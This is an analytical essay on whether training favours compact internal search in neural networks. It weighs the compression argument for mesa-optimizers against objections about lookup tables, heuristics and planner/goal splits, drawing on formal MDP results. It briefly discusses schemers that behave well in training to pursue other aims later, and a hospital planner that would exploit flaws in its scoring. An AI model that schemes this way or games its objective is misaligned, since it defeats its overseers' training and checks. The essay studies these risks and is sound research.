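The unfinished 2025 essay *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* makes a different sceptical argument, that search is not compact inside a transformer even if training does favour compact algorithms. In most programming languages, a search is short because a loop can run the same few lines many times. A transformer uses each weight only once in the pass that produces its next piece of output, so repeating a step within that pass requires another copy of the step in a later layer.

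In the robot example, suppose the rule for one round of marking takes 500 bits. A program with a loop stores the rule once, but a network without loops needs about 40 copies for the longest detours on an 8 by 8 grid. Those copies take 20,000 bits, while the lookup table takes at most 8,064. On the larger grid, the worst detours take about 500,000 rounds, so the copies need 250 million bits. That is far fewer than the table's two trillion, but the network would also need 500,000 layers.

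The essay also argues that gradient descent is unlikely to build the same procedure in many layers at once, because it improves each weight separately. This is only partly right, since gradient descent calculates each weight's effect with the others held fixed but then changes them all together. A commenter pointed out that if one layer performs an optimization step that reduces the error, training will reinforce it even when other layers do nothing similar. That is true of methods in which every step improves the answer, but not of those that are useless until the last step is in place.

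The essay's author at first thought existing research had refuted the argument, because it appeared to show transformers running a form of gradient descent on examples in their input. The author later decided this evidence was too narrow, since it came from simplified one-layer transformers trained on very particular problems. Bush and colleagues provide a more relevant case, having found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built on a ResNet, whose layers do not form a loop. So some planning can develop without a loop, at least on a small board.

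Language models that reason in writing before they answer weaken the objection further. Such a model runs again for each new piece of text and can read what it has already written, so the same weights can carry out many steps of a search. *Why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent* argues that gradient descent puts less pressure on networks to develop general methods because each artificial neuron fires only once per training example. A critic replied in the comments that training on long written reasoning makes each example much larger, so each neuron fires many more times per example.

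Later arguments for search seldom address these points. *Institutional AI* (2026) states that gradient descent prefers compact algorithms with internal search, and cites the low Kolmogorov complexity that a mesa-optimizer can have. Vendrov rejected this measure because it ignores running time. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the more modest claim that searching can be better than memorizing when a model must handle widely varied inputs. That claim does not depend on a preference for short programs and is compatible with most of what Vendrov wrote.

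Written reasoning also lets a model use more computation on harder problems. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes maze experiments in which models trained to write out the steps of A* did much better than models trained to give only the solution, at every amount of training compute tested. The written search can grow exponentially as problems get harder, while the solution grows only in proportion to its number of moves. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a model called Searchformer, which learned to imitate A* on Sokoban and then to solve levels in fewer steps than A* takes. In both cases researchers supplied the search for the models to copy, so the results show that search can be worth the extra computation, but not that pressure for short descriptions produces search.

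## The objection that the argument proves too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. The classic case is Anselm of Canterbury's eleventh-century argument that God must exist, because God is the greatest conceivable being and a being that exists is greater than one that does not. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same steps would prove that a perfect island exists. Such a reply shows that an argument is faulty but not where the fault is. The defender then has to find a relevant difference between the two cases, or narrow a premise until it no longer covers the false one.

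Belrose and Pope make this objection to a related argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Some researchers expect training to produce schemers, AI systems that behave well in training so they can pursue other aims later. One reason they give is that a schemer could have almost any goal, so more of the possible systems are schemers. Belrose and Pope construct a parallel argument that networks should always overfit, fitting their training examples but failing on new ones. In their example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions get every training problem right. Almost all of them fail on new problems, but trained networks generalize.

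In a discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a commenter replied that Hubinger and others who use counting arguments do not count functions. Wentworth, for instance, counts settings of the weights in his compactness argument, and more settings produce a regular function such as addition than produce any single irregular one. The parody therefore does not refute the compression argument, and some of the evidence behind it supports the premise that training favours simplicity. Researchers who rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples got near-perfect training accuracy and test results no better than chance. So networks can represent functions that overfit, but ordinary training favours others. This does not show that the favoured functions involve search.

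### Sorting by shuffling

If training selected purely for brevity, a network trained to sort lists should learn to shuffle them at random until they happen to be in order, as bogosort does, but no network does this. Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses bogosort only as an extreme example of a short search program, so this objection to the compression argument is reconstructed from the example rather than stated by Vendrov.

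The best reply is that training can select only procedures that the network has enough computation to finish. Bogosort has no upper limit on its running time, so a network with a fixed number of layers cannot run it. Hubinger and colleagues also claim only that training favours search when other things, including running time, are equal.

However, once a limit on computation excludes bogosort, the shortest remaining procedure may not be a search. Suppose a system must sort lists of 1,000 items with at most a million comparisons. Insertion sort, which takes each item in turn and slides it into place, needs at most 499,500. Merge sort, which sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves, needs fewer than 9,000 but is a longer program. Pressure for short programs would therefore favor insertion sort, which is not a search because it never compares one complete ordering with another.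 For other tasks, a search does fit the limit. In a maze of 100 by 100 cells, breadth-first search marks each cell at most once and finishes well within a million steps. Proponents therefore have to show, for each task, that the shortest procedure within the limit is a search.

### Recognizing images

The premises of the compression argument do not mention planning, so they also apply to image classification. The rule that assigns the right label to every photograph is very complex, and training favours simple systems. If search is a good way to compress complex rules, networks that label photographs should search too. This version of the objection is also a reconstruction, but Hubinger and colleagues themselves write that image classifiers do not in general perform optimization.

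Search shortens a description only if a test for good answers is shorter than a procedure that produces them directly. In chess, a few lines of code can test for checkmate, while an explicit list of good moves would be enormous. By contrast, to label a photograph by search, a system would have to score how well each possible label fits, and a function that does this is already a classifier. If that function takes ten million bits, a loop that tries every label adds a few hundred more, so search doesn't make the description shorter.

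This reply does not cover every image task. Engineers have built a classifier for handwritten digits that contains a model of how images of each digit vary. It searches for the version of each digit that best reproduces the input, then chooses the digit with the closest match. Search may well give a shorter description here, because instructions for drawing a 7 could be shorter than a list of features that identify a 7 in any handwriting. But the engineers designed the search, so the example is not evidence that training would find it.

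Evan Hubinger describes another exception in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. Suppose a system must label each new image using a set of labelled images that comes with it. The labels can change every time, so no single stored classifier will work. He thinks the fastest way to solve all such tasks may well be some form of machine learning, which searches through possible rules for one that fits. He is concerned with speed, but this procedure is also far shorter to describe than a list of classifiers for every possible set of labels.

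Hubinger and colleagues give a separate reason to expect search in tasks that involve predicting people. Because people often plan, a system that predicts them may need machinery for planning, and it could then use that machinery itself. This reason could apply to a text predictor even if training had no preference for short programs.

### A learner that stores no facts

If a searching system can leave out whatever it can find while running, the shortest learner would seem to store a general learning procedure and no facts. Yet language models store a great many facts. This objection is a reconstruction, but Vendrov came close to it when he asked what short description GPT-3 could have, given its 175 billion parameters. Vladimir Nesov answered that he had meant "short" only in a relative sense. He argued that a network can still memorize almost all of its training data, but that training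 is less likely to select a network the more details its behaviour depends on.

Most facts also cannot be worked out by reasoning. A system that has never come across the capital of Australia cannot deduce its name. The minimum description length principle would therefore favour storing such facts. Suppose a system without the fact gives the right name a probability of 1 in 32, so the name takes five bits to encode each time it appears. Storing the fact takes 30 bits and reduces those five bits to almost zero, so it gives the shorter total description after the sixth appearance.

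The objection is stronger for facts that a system could derive, such as the product of two three-digit numbers. A measure that counts only length would favour a short multiplication routine over a stored table of all the products, however slow the routine was. People memorize multiplication tables to save time. If a network stores many answers that it has the capacity to compute, either its training puts little weight on brevity or saving computation matters more.

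Stored facts can also make the saving from search look small. Suppose one system contains a billion bits of facts and a 2,000-bit search procedure, while another has the same facts and a million bits of heuristics. The first is only about 0.1% shorter. The saving of 998,000 bits could still matter a great deal if training penalizes every bit, but it makes no difference if training only has to fit the system into a network of limited size and both systems fit.

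### Compressible systems and systems that search

Even if training favours short descriptions, a further step is needed to show that it favours mesa-optimizers, as John Maxwell pointed out in a comment on Evan Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* (evhub, 2019). Hubinger had argued that larger networks can be simpler than smaller ones, and that this matters because mesa-optimizers are simple, compressed policies. Maxwell replied that mesa-optimizers and the networks gradient descent finds might both be compressible without overlapping. Being compressible does not make a network likely to be a mesa-optimizer, just as being a mammal does not make a cat likely to be a dog.

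For example, suppose 1,000 equally short programs solve a task and ten of them search. A process that selects only for shortness would choose a searching program 1% of the time. This would be true even if all ten were much shorter than a lookup table, because the other 990 would be too.

Proponents can reply that a preference for brevity favours the shortest program, not just any short one, and that in tasks such as chess the shortest may well be a search. This is a good reply if true, but showing that it is true requires comparing search with compact policies that are neither tables nor searches. Hubinger and colleagues compare search mainly with memorizing the correct output for each input.

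Maxwell also distinguished a system that could be compressed from one that training has compressed. The robot's lookup table could be compressed into a search program and a map, but the table contains no search. Likewise, a network's behaviour might have a short description while its weights store that behaviour piece by piece. Maxwell saw no reason to expect such a network to apply the general method in a very new context. He was less confident about recurrent networks, and he expected a preference for short descriptions to matter in the long run because removing redundancy is so useful.

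*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) distinguishes describing a system as a device, by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, from describing it as an agent, by the function it optimizes. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose moves without tree search, is much simpler to describe as an agent. A device description would consist mostly of a long list of weights, while an agent description can state in a few words that the network's goal is to win at Go.

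Yet they use this network as an example of an entirely reactive system. One of Vendrov's critics, who counted the similar network in AlphaZero as performing search, might disagree. The short description cannot settle whether the network searches, because it describes only the network's behaviour. Orseau and colleagues also note that if running time is ignored, describing any agent as a device lengthens the description by at most the length of an interpreter for agents.

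### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann's work on splitting a person's policy into a planner and a reward function shows that the length of a description reveals little about goals. Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed policy.

A preference for short descriptions does not solve the problem. The proof starts from the shortest planner and reward function that together produce the policy, and builds other pairs from them:

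1. Apply the planner to the reward function to recover the policy.
2. Build a planner that returns this policy whatever reward function it receives.
3. Pair the new planner with a reward function that is zero everywhere.

These steps take only a few instructions, so the new pair is at most *c* bits longer than the shortest, where *c* is small in any reasonable programming language. Similar steps produce the pair described earlier, in which the reward function rewards the planner for following the policy.

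The goal can even be reversed without changing the behaviour. For a planner *p* and reward function *R*, define the opposite planner by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), because the two minus signs cancel. An excellent chess player who wants to win therefore has almost the same description length as a player who wants to lose and always chooses the worst moves for losing. Armstrong and Mindermann extend their result to two measures that also count running time, though for some of the pairs they must assume that the planner can read the reward function's code.

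They also argue, without proving it, that the split most people would find reasonable is much longer than the shortest one. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong says more simply that human biases and preferences together contain more information than human behaviour does.

A critic objected that this argument proves too much. Physicists split the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws, and they too could choose a degenerate split, such as empty initial conditions and a law that generates every event. Yet most people think simplicity helps physicists find the right laws. The critic added that the reasonable split might be the shortest way to generate a person's policy. The degenerate splits would then be slightly longer, because they would contain the reasonable one.

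Armstrong replied that predicting events is like learning a person's policy, which he assumes is already known. Separating preferences from biases is a further step. The reasonable split must also specify how biased the person is in each situation, and nobody has found a simple way to calculate this from the policy. His reply is persuasive for people, whose biases are intricate, but less so for a trained system with few biases. For a program that plays chess by exhaustive search, the shortest description may well be a search procedure plus the goal of checkmate.

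Applied to trained systems, the theorem implies that a preference for short descriptions of behaviour cannot reliably single out one split into planner and goal, because the descriptions of other splits are within a few bits of the same length. It does not imply that a system without search can have as short a description as one with it. In the robot example, the shortest description of the policy might be the search program and map. In that case, a planner that ignores its reward function and always returns this policy would still run breadth-first search if it generated the policy with the shortest program. The degenerate split changes which part of the system counts as the goal while leaving the search in place.

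The theorem also assumes that the observer sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which reading the algorithm helps. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and she calls his bet with a strong hand. Her algorithm might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, which suggests that she wants the money. Or it might estimate that chance from Bob's confident behaviour and call if it is below one half, which suggests that she wants him to win. Both algorithms make the same move here, but someone who read the code could tell them apart, if the variables mean what their names suggest. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer by its internal structure, so the theorem does not make their question unanswerable.

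Finding search inside a system also does not settle what the system will do. Belrose and Pope describe a hospital program that uses a language model to generate many operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the plan with the lowest score. Its choices depend on the plans the language model tends to propose as well as on the score. If the program generates a very large number of plans, they expect it to pick one that exploits mistakes in the scoring, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. The program searches in the narrow sense, but they do not expect it to scheme to prevent lawsuits. Hubinger and colleagues likewise say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives.

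### A narrower argument

A restricted version of the compression argument survives these objections. It applies to tasks where good actions vary irregularly across many situations but a short test can identify good outcomes. The system must either receive the details of each situation as input or be able to reuse stored details across many situations. Search must also fit within the available computation, and any other method that works must need a clearly longer description. Solving varied mazes with the layout in view is a good candidate if detours matter; otherwise, wall-following would be a shorter solution. Sorting lists, labelling photographs with fixed labels and repeating one route through a hidden maze are not good candidates.

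The relevant measure of simplicity is the length of the trained system itself, in a code that reflects how network weights implement procedures. A short program that imitates the system's behaviour doesn't show that the system is simple. Proponents also have to choose the code independently of their conclusion. Belrose and Pope point out that in an efficient code, which gives likely systems short descriptions, "simple" just means "likely". The claim that training favours simple systems is then true by definition, and proponents would have to know that training tends to produce search before they could call search simple.

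A simple model shows how strong the pressure must be. Suppose each extra bit divides a system's odds of selection by 2ʷ, so that *w* = 0 means no preference for brevity and *w* = 1 halves the odds for every bit. If search is *d* bits shorter than its best rival, brevity multiplies the odds in its favour by 2ʷᵈ. The rival may have its own advantage, a factor of 2ᵃ, because it uses computation better or because gradient descent can reach it more easily. Training then favours search only if *wd* > *a*.

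Suppose *a* is 100. If a lookup table is two trillion bits longer than the search procedure, a *w* of one billionth gives *wd* = 2,000, well above *a*. If a set of heuristics is only 500 bits longer than the search procedure, *w* has to exceed 0.2 for *wd* to exceed *a*. If the heuristics are shorter than the search procedure, no preference for brevity can favour search.

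## How large a lookup table would be, and what else could replace it

A preference for brevity helps search most when the only alternative is a lookup table. The robot's table had just 4,032 entries because its position and destination told it everything it needed to know. An agent that cannot observe everything relevant may have to act on its whole history of observations, so its table needs an entry for every history it might have. With |*O*| possible observations at each step and *T* steps, the number of entries is

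|*O*| + |*O*|² + … + |*O*|ᵀ.

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig describe a table-driven agent that adds each new observation to its record and looks up the whole record to find an action. One of their examples is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. At each step it observes which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible observations. Over 10 steps the table needs 1,398,100 entries, and over 20 steps about 1.5 trillion. A short rule works just as well: clean the square if it is dirty, and otherwise move to the other one. The rule ignores past observations, so it only has to cover four cases.

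The textbook's realistic example is an automated taxi with one camera. Each frame has 1,080 by 720 pixels at 24 bits per pixel, or about 18.7 million bits. At 30 frames per second, an hour of driving produces 108,000 frames and about two trillion bits. A lookup table would need an entry for every possible hour of video, or about 2 to the power of two trillion entries, which agrees with the textbook's figure of more than 10^600,000,000,000. Even chess would need a table of at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms.

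Russell and Norvig point out that the table-driven agent would do exactly what its designers want if someone could fill in the table. But no physical agent has room for the table, no designer has time to create it, and no agent could learn all its entries from experience. The last obstacle would remain even with unlimited storage, because a trained system meets only a tiny fraction of the possible histories and needs some way to handle the rest.

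### A machine that converses from memory

Philosophers have studied a similar table for conversation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that could pass the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Its programmers list every hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and types the next line. It searches its records in the everyday sense, but it does not score possible replies against an objective. Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though its replies are as good as a person's.

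Block considered the objection that such a machine would be impossibly large. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of sentences. He also described a version that stores a tree with one reply to each remark. If the judge types half the sentences, only those 50 create new branches, which reduces the number of strings to about 10⁷⁵⁰. Block replied that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case the tapes could fit inside a human head.

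Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. He estimated that the universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, even with one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physics allows. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about 10²⁰⁰ typical passages of 670 characters. This limits the machine to conversations of about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even with 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words. He also rejected Block's suggestion about divisible matter, because current physics limits the information in a region by its surface area, however finely matter divides.

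A table that filled the universe would also take billions of years to deliver some of its answers, because signals take time to travel. Shieber (2014) accounts for this delay in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, and the limit falls to about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit is less than six seconds.

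These calculations rule out the table, but they do not show that a compact replacement exists or what it would look like. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson considered the possibility that every program able to pass the test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. The giant table would then be close to the best possible design. He saw no compelling evidence for this, and if the brain is an efficient computer, it is a counterexample. He also mentioned the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find, which matters here because a short program can affect the outcome of training only if training can reach it.

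Aaronson also describes some philosophers' view that a compact program would have to represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason. Reasoning could include search, but the need for a compact program does not by itself show that the program must search.

A table's contents may also come from a search that someone ran earlier. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that automatic rules could turn a program that modelled a human mind into a table by working out every reply in advance. The robot's table would be a simple example if breadth-first search had filled it in.

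### Smaller tables

A table does not always have to cover every history. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that in a deterministic environment, where the same actions always have the same results, the table only needs to store the best sequence of actions from start to finish. If the vacuum cleaner always starts on square A, both squares start dirty and dirt never returns, the table needs only three entries: clean, move right, clean.

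Chance makes the table larger, but not always as large as the full one. If either square may become dirty again at any time, the vacuum cleaner's moves determine where it is but not whether its current square is dirty. This leaves two possible observations at each step instead of four, so a table for 10 steps needs 2,046 entries instead of 1,398,100. The taxi's camera could record so many different things at each step that this saving would hardly help.

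A table of the situations that arise in training can also be fairly small. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied trained for 250 million moves. Storing one of four directions for each move would take 500 million bits, or about 60 megabytes, plus the space needed to identify each situation. Such a table would be no help on a new level, which matters more than its size.

Abstraction deals with new situations by grouping them with familiar ones. McDermott gives the example of a judge who says, "My name is Pradeep", and later asks the machine to recall the name. An exhaustive table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program that stores the name and retrieves it later needs only one branch. This saves an enormous amount of space without comparing any candidate replies.

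McDermott doubts that a few such tricks could replace the whole table. Even after restricting the judge mostly to common words, he counted about 10^367 possible inputs per turn. He put the full tree at about 10^17,500 nodes, although his figures of 10^367 inputs per turn and 50 exchanges give about 10^18,350. He argues that a serious reduction would require research on how to represent knowledge and how language works. This is a good argument against the view that a slightly longer list of tricks would be enough, but it does not imply that search would have to replace the table.

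### Compact policies that do not search

Several familiar kinds of program are far smaller than a table and never compare candidate actions:

- **Decision trees** ask about one feature at a time. A tree that asks at most five yes-or-no questions has at most 32 endpoints, even if each camera frame contains millions of bits.
- **Smooth functions** give similar outputs for similar inputs. A car can stay in its lane by adding a multiple of its distance from the centre to a multiple of its angle to the road. Two 16-bit numbers specify this formula, whereas a table with 1,000 distances, 1,000 angles and eight bits per entry takes eight million bits.
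- **Collections of heuristics** cover many cases with a few rules each. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It looked for key words, ranked them and gave a stock response to the most important one.

Many of these programs only approximate the policy they replace. Block notes that ELIZA was remarkably good at fooling people in short conversations, but people who set out to test it were rarely fooled for long. ELIZA is therefore evidence that heuristics can respond to a vast number of inputs in very little space, but not that they can always respond well. Block also suggests that a small set of stored conversations plus "a bag of tricks" might do as well as most people.

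Some heuristics also need memory. Russell and Norvig give the taxi a rule to brake when the car in front is braking. The rule can fail with a single frame of video, because an older car's brake lights can look the same as its ordinary tail lights. Keeping the previous frame lets the taxi detect when the lights come on. The program then uses part of its history, but it still doesn't need a table of histories or a search through possible futures.

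Neural networks also avoid explicit tables. If each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights takes 16 bits, the network occupies 2.8 trillion bits. It can respond to far more conversations than Block's machine could store, though not always sensibly. It is too small to store a separate reply to each conversation, but its size doesn't show whether it searches.

### One game, three programs

In some tasks a table, a rule and a search produce the same behaviour, so we can compare their lengths directly. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A program has to choose a move for any heap of up to a million counters.

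A table stores the best move for each heap. Two bits are enough to distinguish the three moves, so the table takes two million bits.

The program divides the number of counters by four and takes the remainder, or one counter if the remainder is zero. This leaves the opponent with a multiple of four whenever possible. If the opponent then takes one counter, the program takes three, and if the opponent takes two, the program takes two. The heap therefore stays at a multiple of four after each of the program's turns until it is empty. Written in Python, this rule is about 20 characters, or 160 bits.

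The search starts with the empty heap, which is lost for the player about to move, and works upwards. For each heap it tries taking one, two, then three counters until it finds a move that leaves the opponent with a lost heap. If there is no such move, it marks the heap as lost and takes one counter. The program is about 110 characters long, or 880 bits.

| Method | Length | Work for a heap of one million |
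|---|---|---|
| Table | 2,000,000 bits | One read |
| Rule | About 160 bits | One division |
| Search | About 880 bits | Up to three moves tried for each of a million heaps |

These lengths leave out the programming language and the few instructions needed to read the table. The table is more than 2,000 times as long as the search, which is more than five times as long as the rule. Pressure for brevity would therefore eliminate the table and then favour the rule over the search.

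If each game came with its own list of allowed moves, the remainder rule would not always work. It would fail, for example, if players could take only two, five or eleven counters. The search program could read each new list and otherwise stay the same. A program without search would need a rule that worked for every list, or a separate rule for each one. There are about a million possible lists with moves of up to 20 counters, so search is a strong candidate for the shortest program.

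The boundary between these methods is not sharp, because the rule could also compute the remainder and then look up the move in a table of four entries. A commenter on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* used a similar mixture to argue that lookup and direct computation lie on a spectrum. The commenter's other example was a program that tries every possible output until one passes a test. The post's author agreed that there is a range of ways to compute a function, and that some need much longer programs than others.

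### From impossible tables to planning

AI researchers had a similar dispute in 1989. Some had proposed robots that would store a response to every situation instead of planning as they went. Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* that these responses would take up too much space, even in a form more compact than a table. The form he considered was a circuit made of gates, each of which combines two yes-or-no signals into one.

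In the simplest case, a robot has *n* yes-or-no sensors and decides only whether to act. The sensors distinguish 2ⁿ situations, so there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible policies. In a circuit of *g* gates, each gate can be one of 16 types and each of the 2*g* + 1 connections can come from any of *g* + *n* sources, so there are at most 16ᵍ(*g* + *n*)²ᵍ⁺¹ such circuits. Setting the two numbers equal gives the number of gates a typical policy needs, which is about 31,000 with 20 sensors and about 15 billion with 40. Ginsberg concluded that an agent in a complex environment has to do some of its thinking at run time.

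In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the calculation applies only to arbitrary functions. The same reasoning would imply that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have regularities that a small circuit can exploit.

Ginsberg's example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 362,880 situations. Chapman's program Blockhead solved a harder version with 45 blocks and about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements. It copied any stack it was shown, using a circuit of only 152 gates and a visual system that could track a few marked points. To place each block, it read the next letter in the original stack, found a block with that letter, moved anything on top of that block to the table and added the block to the copy. It did not need to identify the blocks it cleared away,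 so most differences between arrangements did not affect what it did.

The circuit takes about 3,000 bits to describe, at roughly 20 bits per gate. That figure excludes the visual system, which did much of the processing and read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. Ginsberg had already complained that another researcher's solution relied on sensors designed for the problem. Chapman's visual operations were more general, but a fair comparison should still count them. Even so, Blockhead handled every arrangement without using a table or comparing plans.

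Chapman accepted that many tasks require people or machines to make plans, and Ginsberg did not object to storing responses to all the likely situations. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, he distinguished plans that cover every situation from stored plans that cover only some and mainly save the results of earlier planning. An agent could use stored plans for familiar problems and search only when it meets a new one.

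Ginsberg also recognized that his calculation creates a problem for planning, because a computer that runs a planner is itself a collection of gates and so cannot produce most policies compactly either. He still expected planning programs to work, because people can figure out what to do and the world behaves in predictable ways. But predictability can make other programs compact too. In the counter game, predictability allows a short rule when the allowed moves are fixed, and it may favour search when they vary. Since a full table is impossible, a capable system must compress its policy somehow, but this does not show that it must do so by searching.

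## When the environment is simpler to describe than the best policy

The compression argument would be much stronger if some environments had a short description but no short rule could reproduce their best policy. Computer scientists have proved several theorems showing that a simple environment can have a complicated best policy. But each theorem uses a different measure of complexity, and a policy that is complicated by one measure can be very short by another.

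### Markov decision processes

In the theorems, an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward rule. The transition rule gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, based only on the current state and action and not on anything earlier. The reward rule gives a number for every state and action. In the robot example, a state is a position and a destination, and the reward could be 1 for arriving. The transition and reward rules make up the environment model.

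An optimal policy earns the most total reward. The value of a state is the total reward an optimal policy earns from that state onwards, and the Q-function gives the total for each first action, assuming optimal actions afterwards. An agent that knows the Q-function can act well without looking ahead by choosing the action with the highest total. Many MDPs discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay.

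A description of an MDP can be far shorter than a list of its transitions. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. One sentence describes this environment, but a full list of its transition probabilities has more than ten million entries. A description of a policy can likewise be far shorter than a list of its action in every state, so a fair comparison uses compact descriptions of both the environment and the policy.

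### An environment with three pieces

Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an MDP whose state *s* is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A whole number *H* sets how far ahead rewards matter, with γ = 1 − 1/*H*. There are two actions:

- action 0 changes *s* to 2*s* mod 1;
- action 1 changes *s* to 2*s* + 2⁻ᴴ mod 1.

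"Mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. The graph of each transition rule has at most three straight pieces, however large *H* is. The reward is 1 if *s* is at least one half and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty of 2(γᴴ⁻¹ − γᴴ) for taking action 1.

The environment is easier to follow in binary, where the digits after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Doubling *s* and dropping the whole-number part removes the first digit and moves the rest one place to the left. The reward, before the fee, is the first digit. The state is therefore like a queue of digits, in which each 1 gives a reward when it reaches the front. Action 1 also adds 1 in place *H* after the shift, so it can turn a 0 into a 1 as the digit enters that place.

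With *H* = 4, γ is 3/4 and the fee is about 0.21. The table shows the best policy starting from *s* = 0.10100110 in binary, or about 0.65.

| Step | State in binary | Fifth digit | Best action | Reward after fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10100110 | 0 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.01011100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10111000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.01110000 | 0 | 1 | −0.21 |
| 5 | 0.11110000 | 0 | 1 | 0.79 |

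At step 1 the fifth digit is 0, and a plain shift would move that 0 into fourth place. Action 1 makes it a 1, which reaches the front at step 5. After four steps of discounting, this 1 is worth (3/4)⁴, or about 0.32, more than the fee. When the fifth digit is already 1, action 1 causes a carry instead. At best, the carry moves a 1 forward by one place, which gains (3/4)³ − (3/4)⁴, or about 0.11, less than the fee. The best policy therefore chooses action 1 whenever digit *H* + 1 is 0. The fee works this way for every *H* above 3, the range Dong and colleagues assume.

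The fifth digit changes every 1/32, so the policy for *H* = 4 alternates between the two actions over 32 intervals. In general the policy has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, which is more than two million for *H* = 20, while the transition rules still have at most three pieces each.

Dong and colleagues proved that to earn even 92% of the optimal reward, a piecewise linear policy needs a number of pieces at least proportional to *e*ᶜᴴ/*H*, for some positive constant *c*. The most common type of artificial neuron computes a function made of two straight pieces, and a network with one hidden layer of *d* such neurons can have at most *d* + 1 pieces. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore needs exponentially many neurons to do well in this environment.

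Extra layers help because the maximum number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. Dong and colleagues also tried networks with *H* layers that imitate repeated planning steps. These networks can represent the Q-function but were hard to train even in a toy environment.

Planning with the model also reduces the number of pieces the stored Q-function needs. If the agent looks *k* steps ahead before relying on that function, 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces are enough for optimal play. But a planner that checks every sequence of actions takes about 2ᵏ times as long. With *H* = 20, looking ten steps ahead reduces the function to 2,048 pieces and multiplies the computation time by about 1,024. Looking 20 steps ahead leaves only two pieces but multiplies the time by about a million.

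### The same policy as a short program

The policy here depends on only one binary digit of `s`, although the example looks like a formal version of the compression claim, in which a planner turns a tiny model into an enormous policy. In Python the policy is `int(s*2**(H+1))%2==0`, which takes 20 characters, or 160 bits. The transition rule, `(2*s+a/2**H)%1`, takes 14 characters. A program that searched would need the transition rule, the reward rule and a planning procedure, so it would be longer than the direct rule and much slower.

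| Measure, with *H* = 20 | Transition rules | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Straight pieces | At most 3 for each action | 2,097,152 |
| Python code | 14 characters | 20 characters |
| Logic gates, with *s* in binary | Enough to carry through up to 20 digits | One gate, which reverses digit 21 |

The policy takes fewer gates to compute than the environment. A preference for short programs or small circuits would favour the direct rule here. Only a preference for few straight pieces would favour planning.

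Under Kolmogorov complexity, the policy cannot be exponentially more complex than the model in this or any similar environment, because the earlier bound limits the difference to roughly the length of a planner. A theorem that proves an exponential gap must therefore restrict computation, for example by limiting the number of layers or the running time.

The form of storage matters for value functions too. In discussing methods that store the value function as a decision tree or a similar diagram, *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) notes that researchers recognized early on that trivial MDPs can need exponentially large value functions. A tree needs a separate endpoint for each different value, whereas a weighted sum of features can give every state its own value without exponential storage. For instance, if 20 switches add 1, 2, 4 and so on to a state's value when they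 are on, a tree needs about a million endpoints and a weighted sum needs 20 weights.

Other environments may offer no such shortcut. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 environments at random, with transition rules of at most four pieces and a horizon of ten steps. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they generated rules that fluctuated more, 68.7% of the best policies had more than 1,000 pieces.

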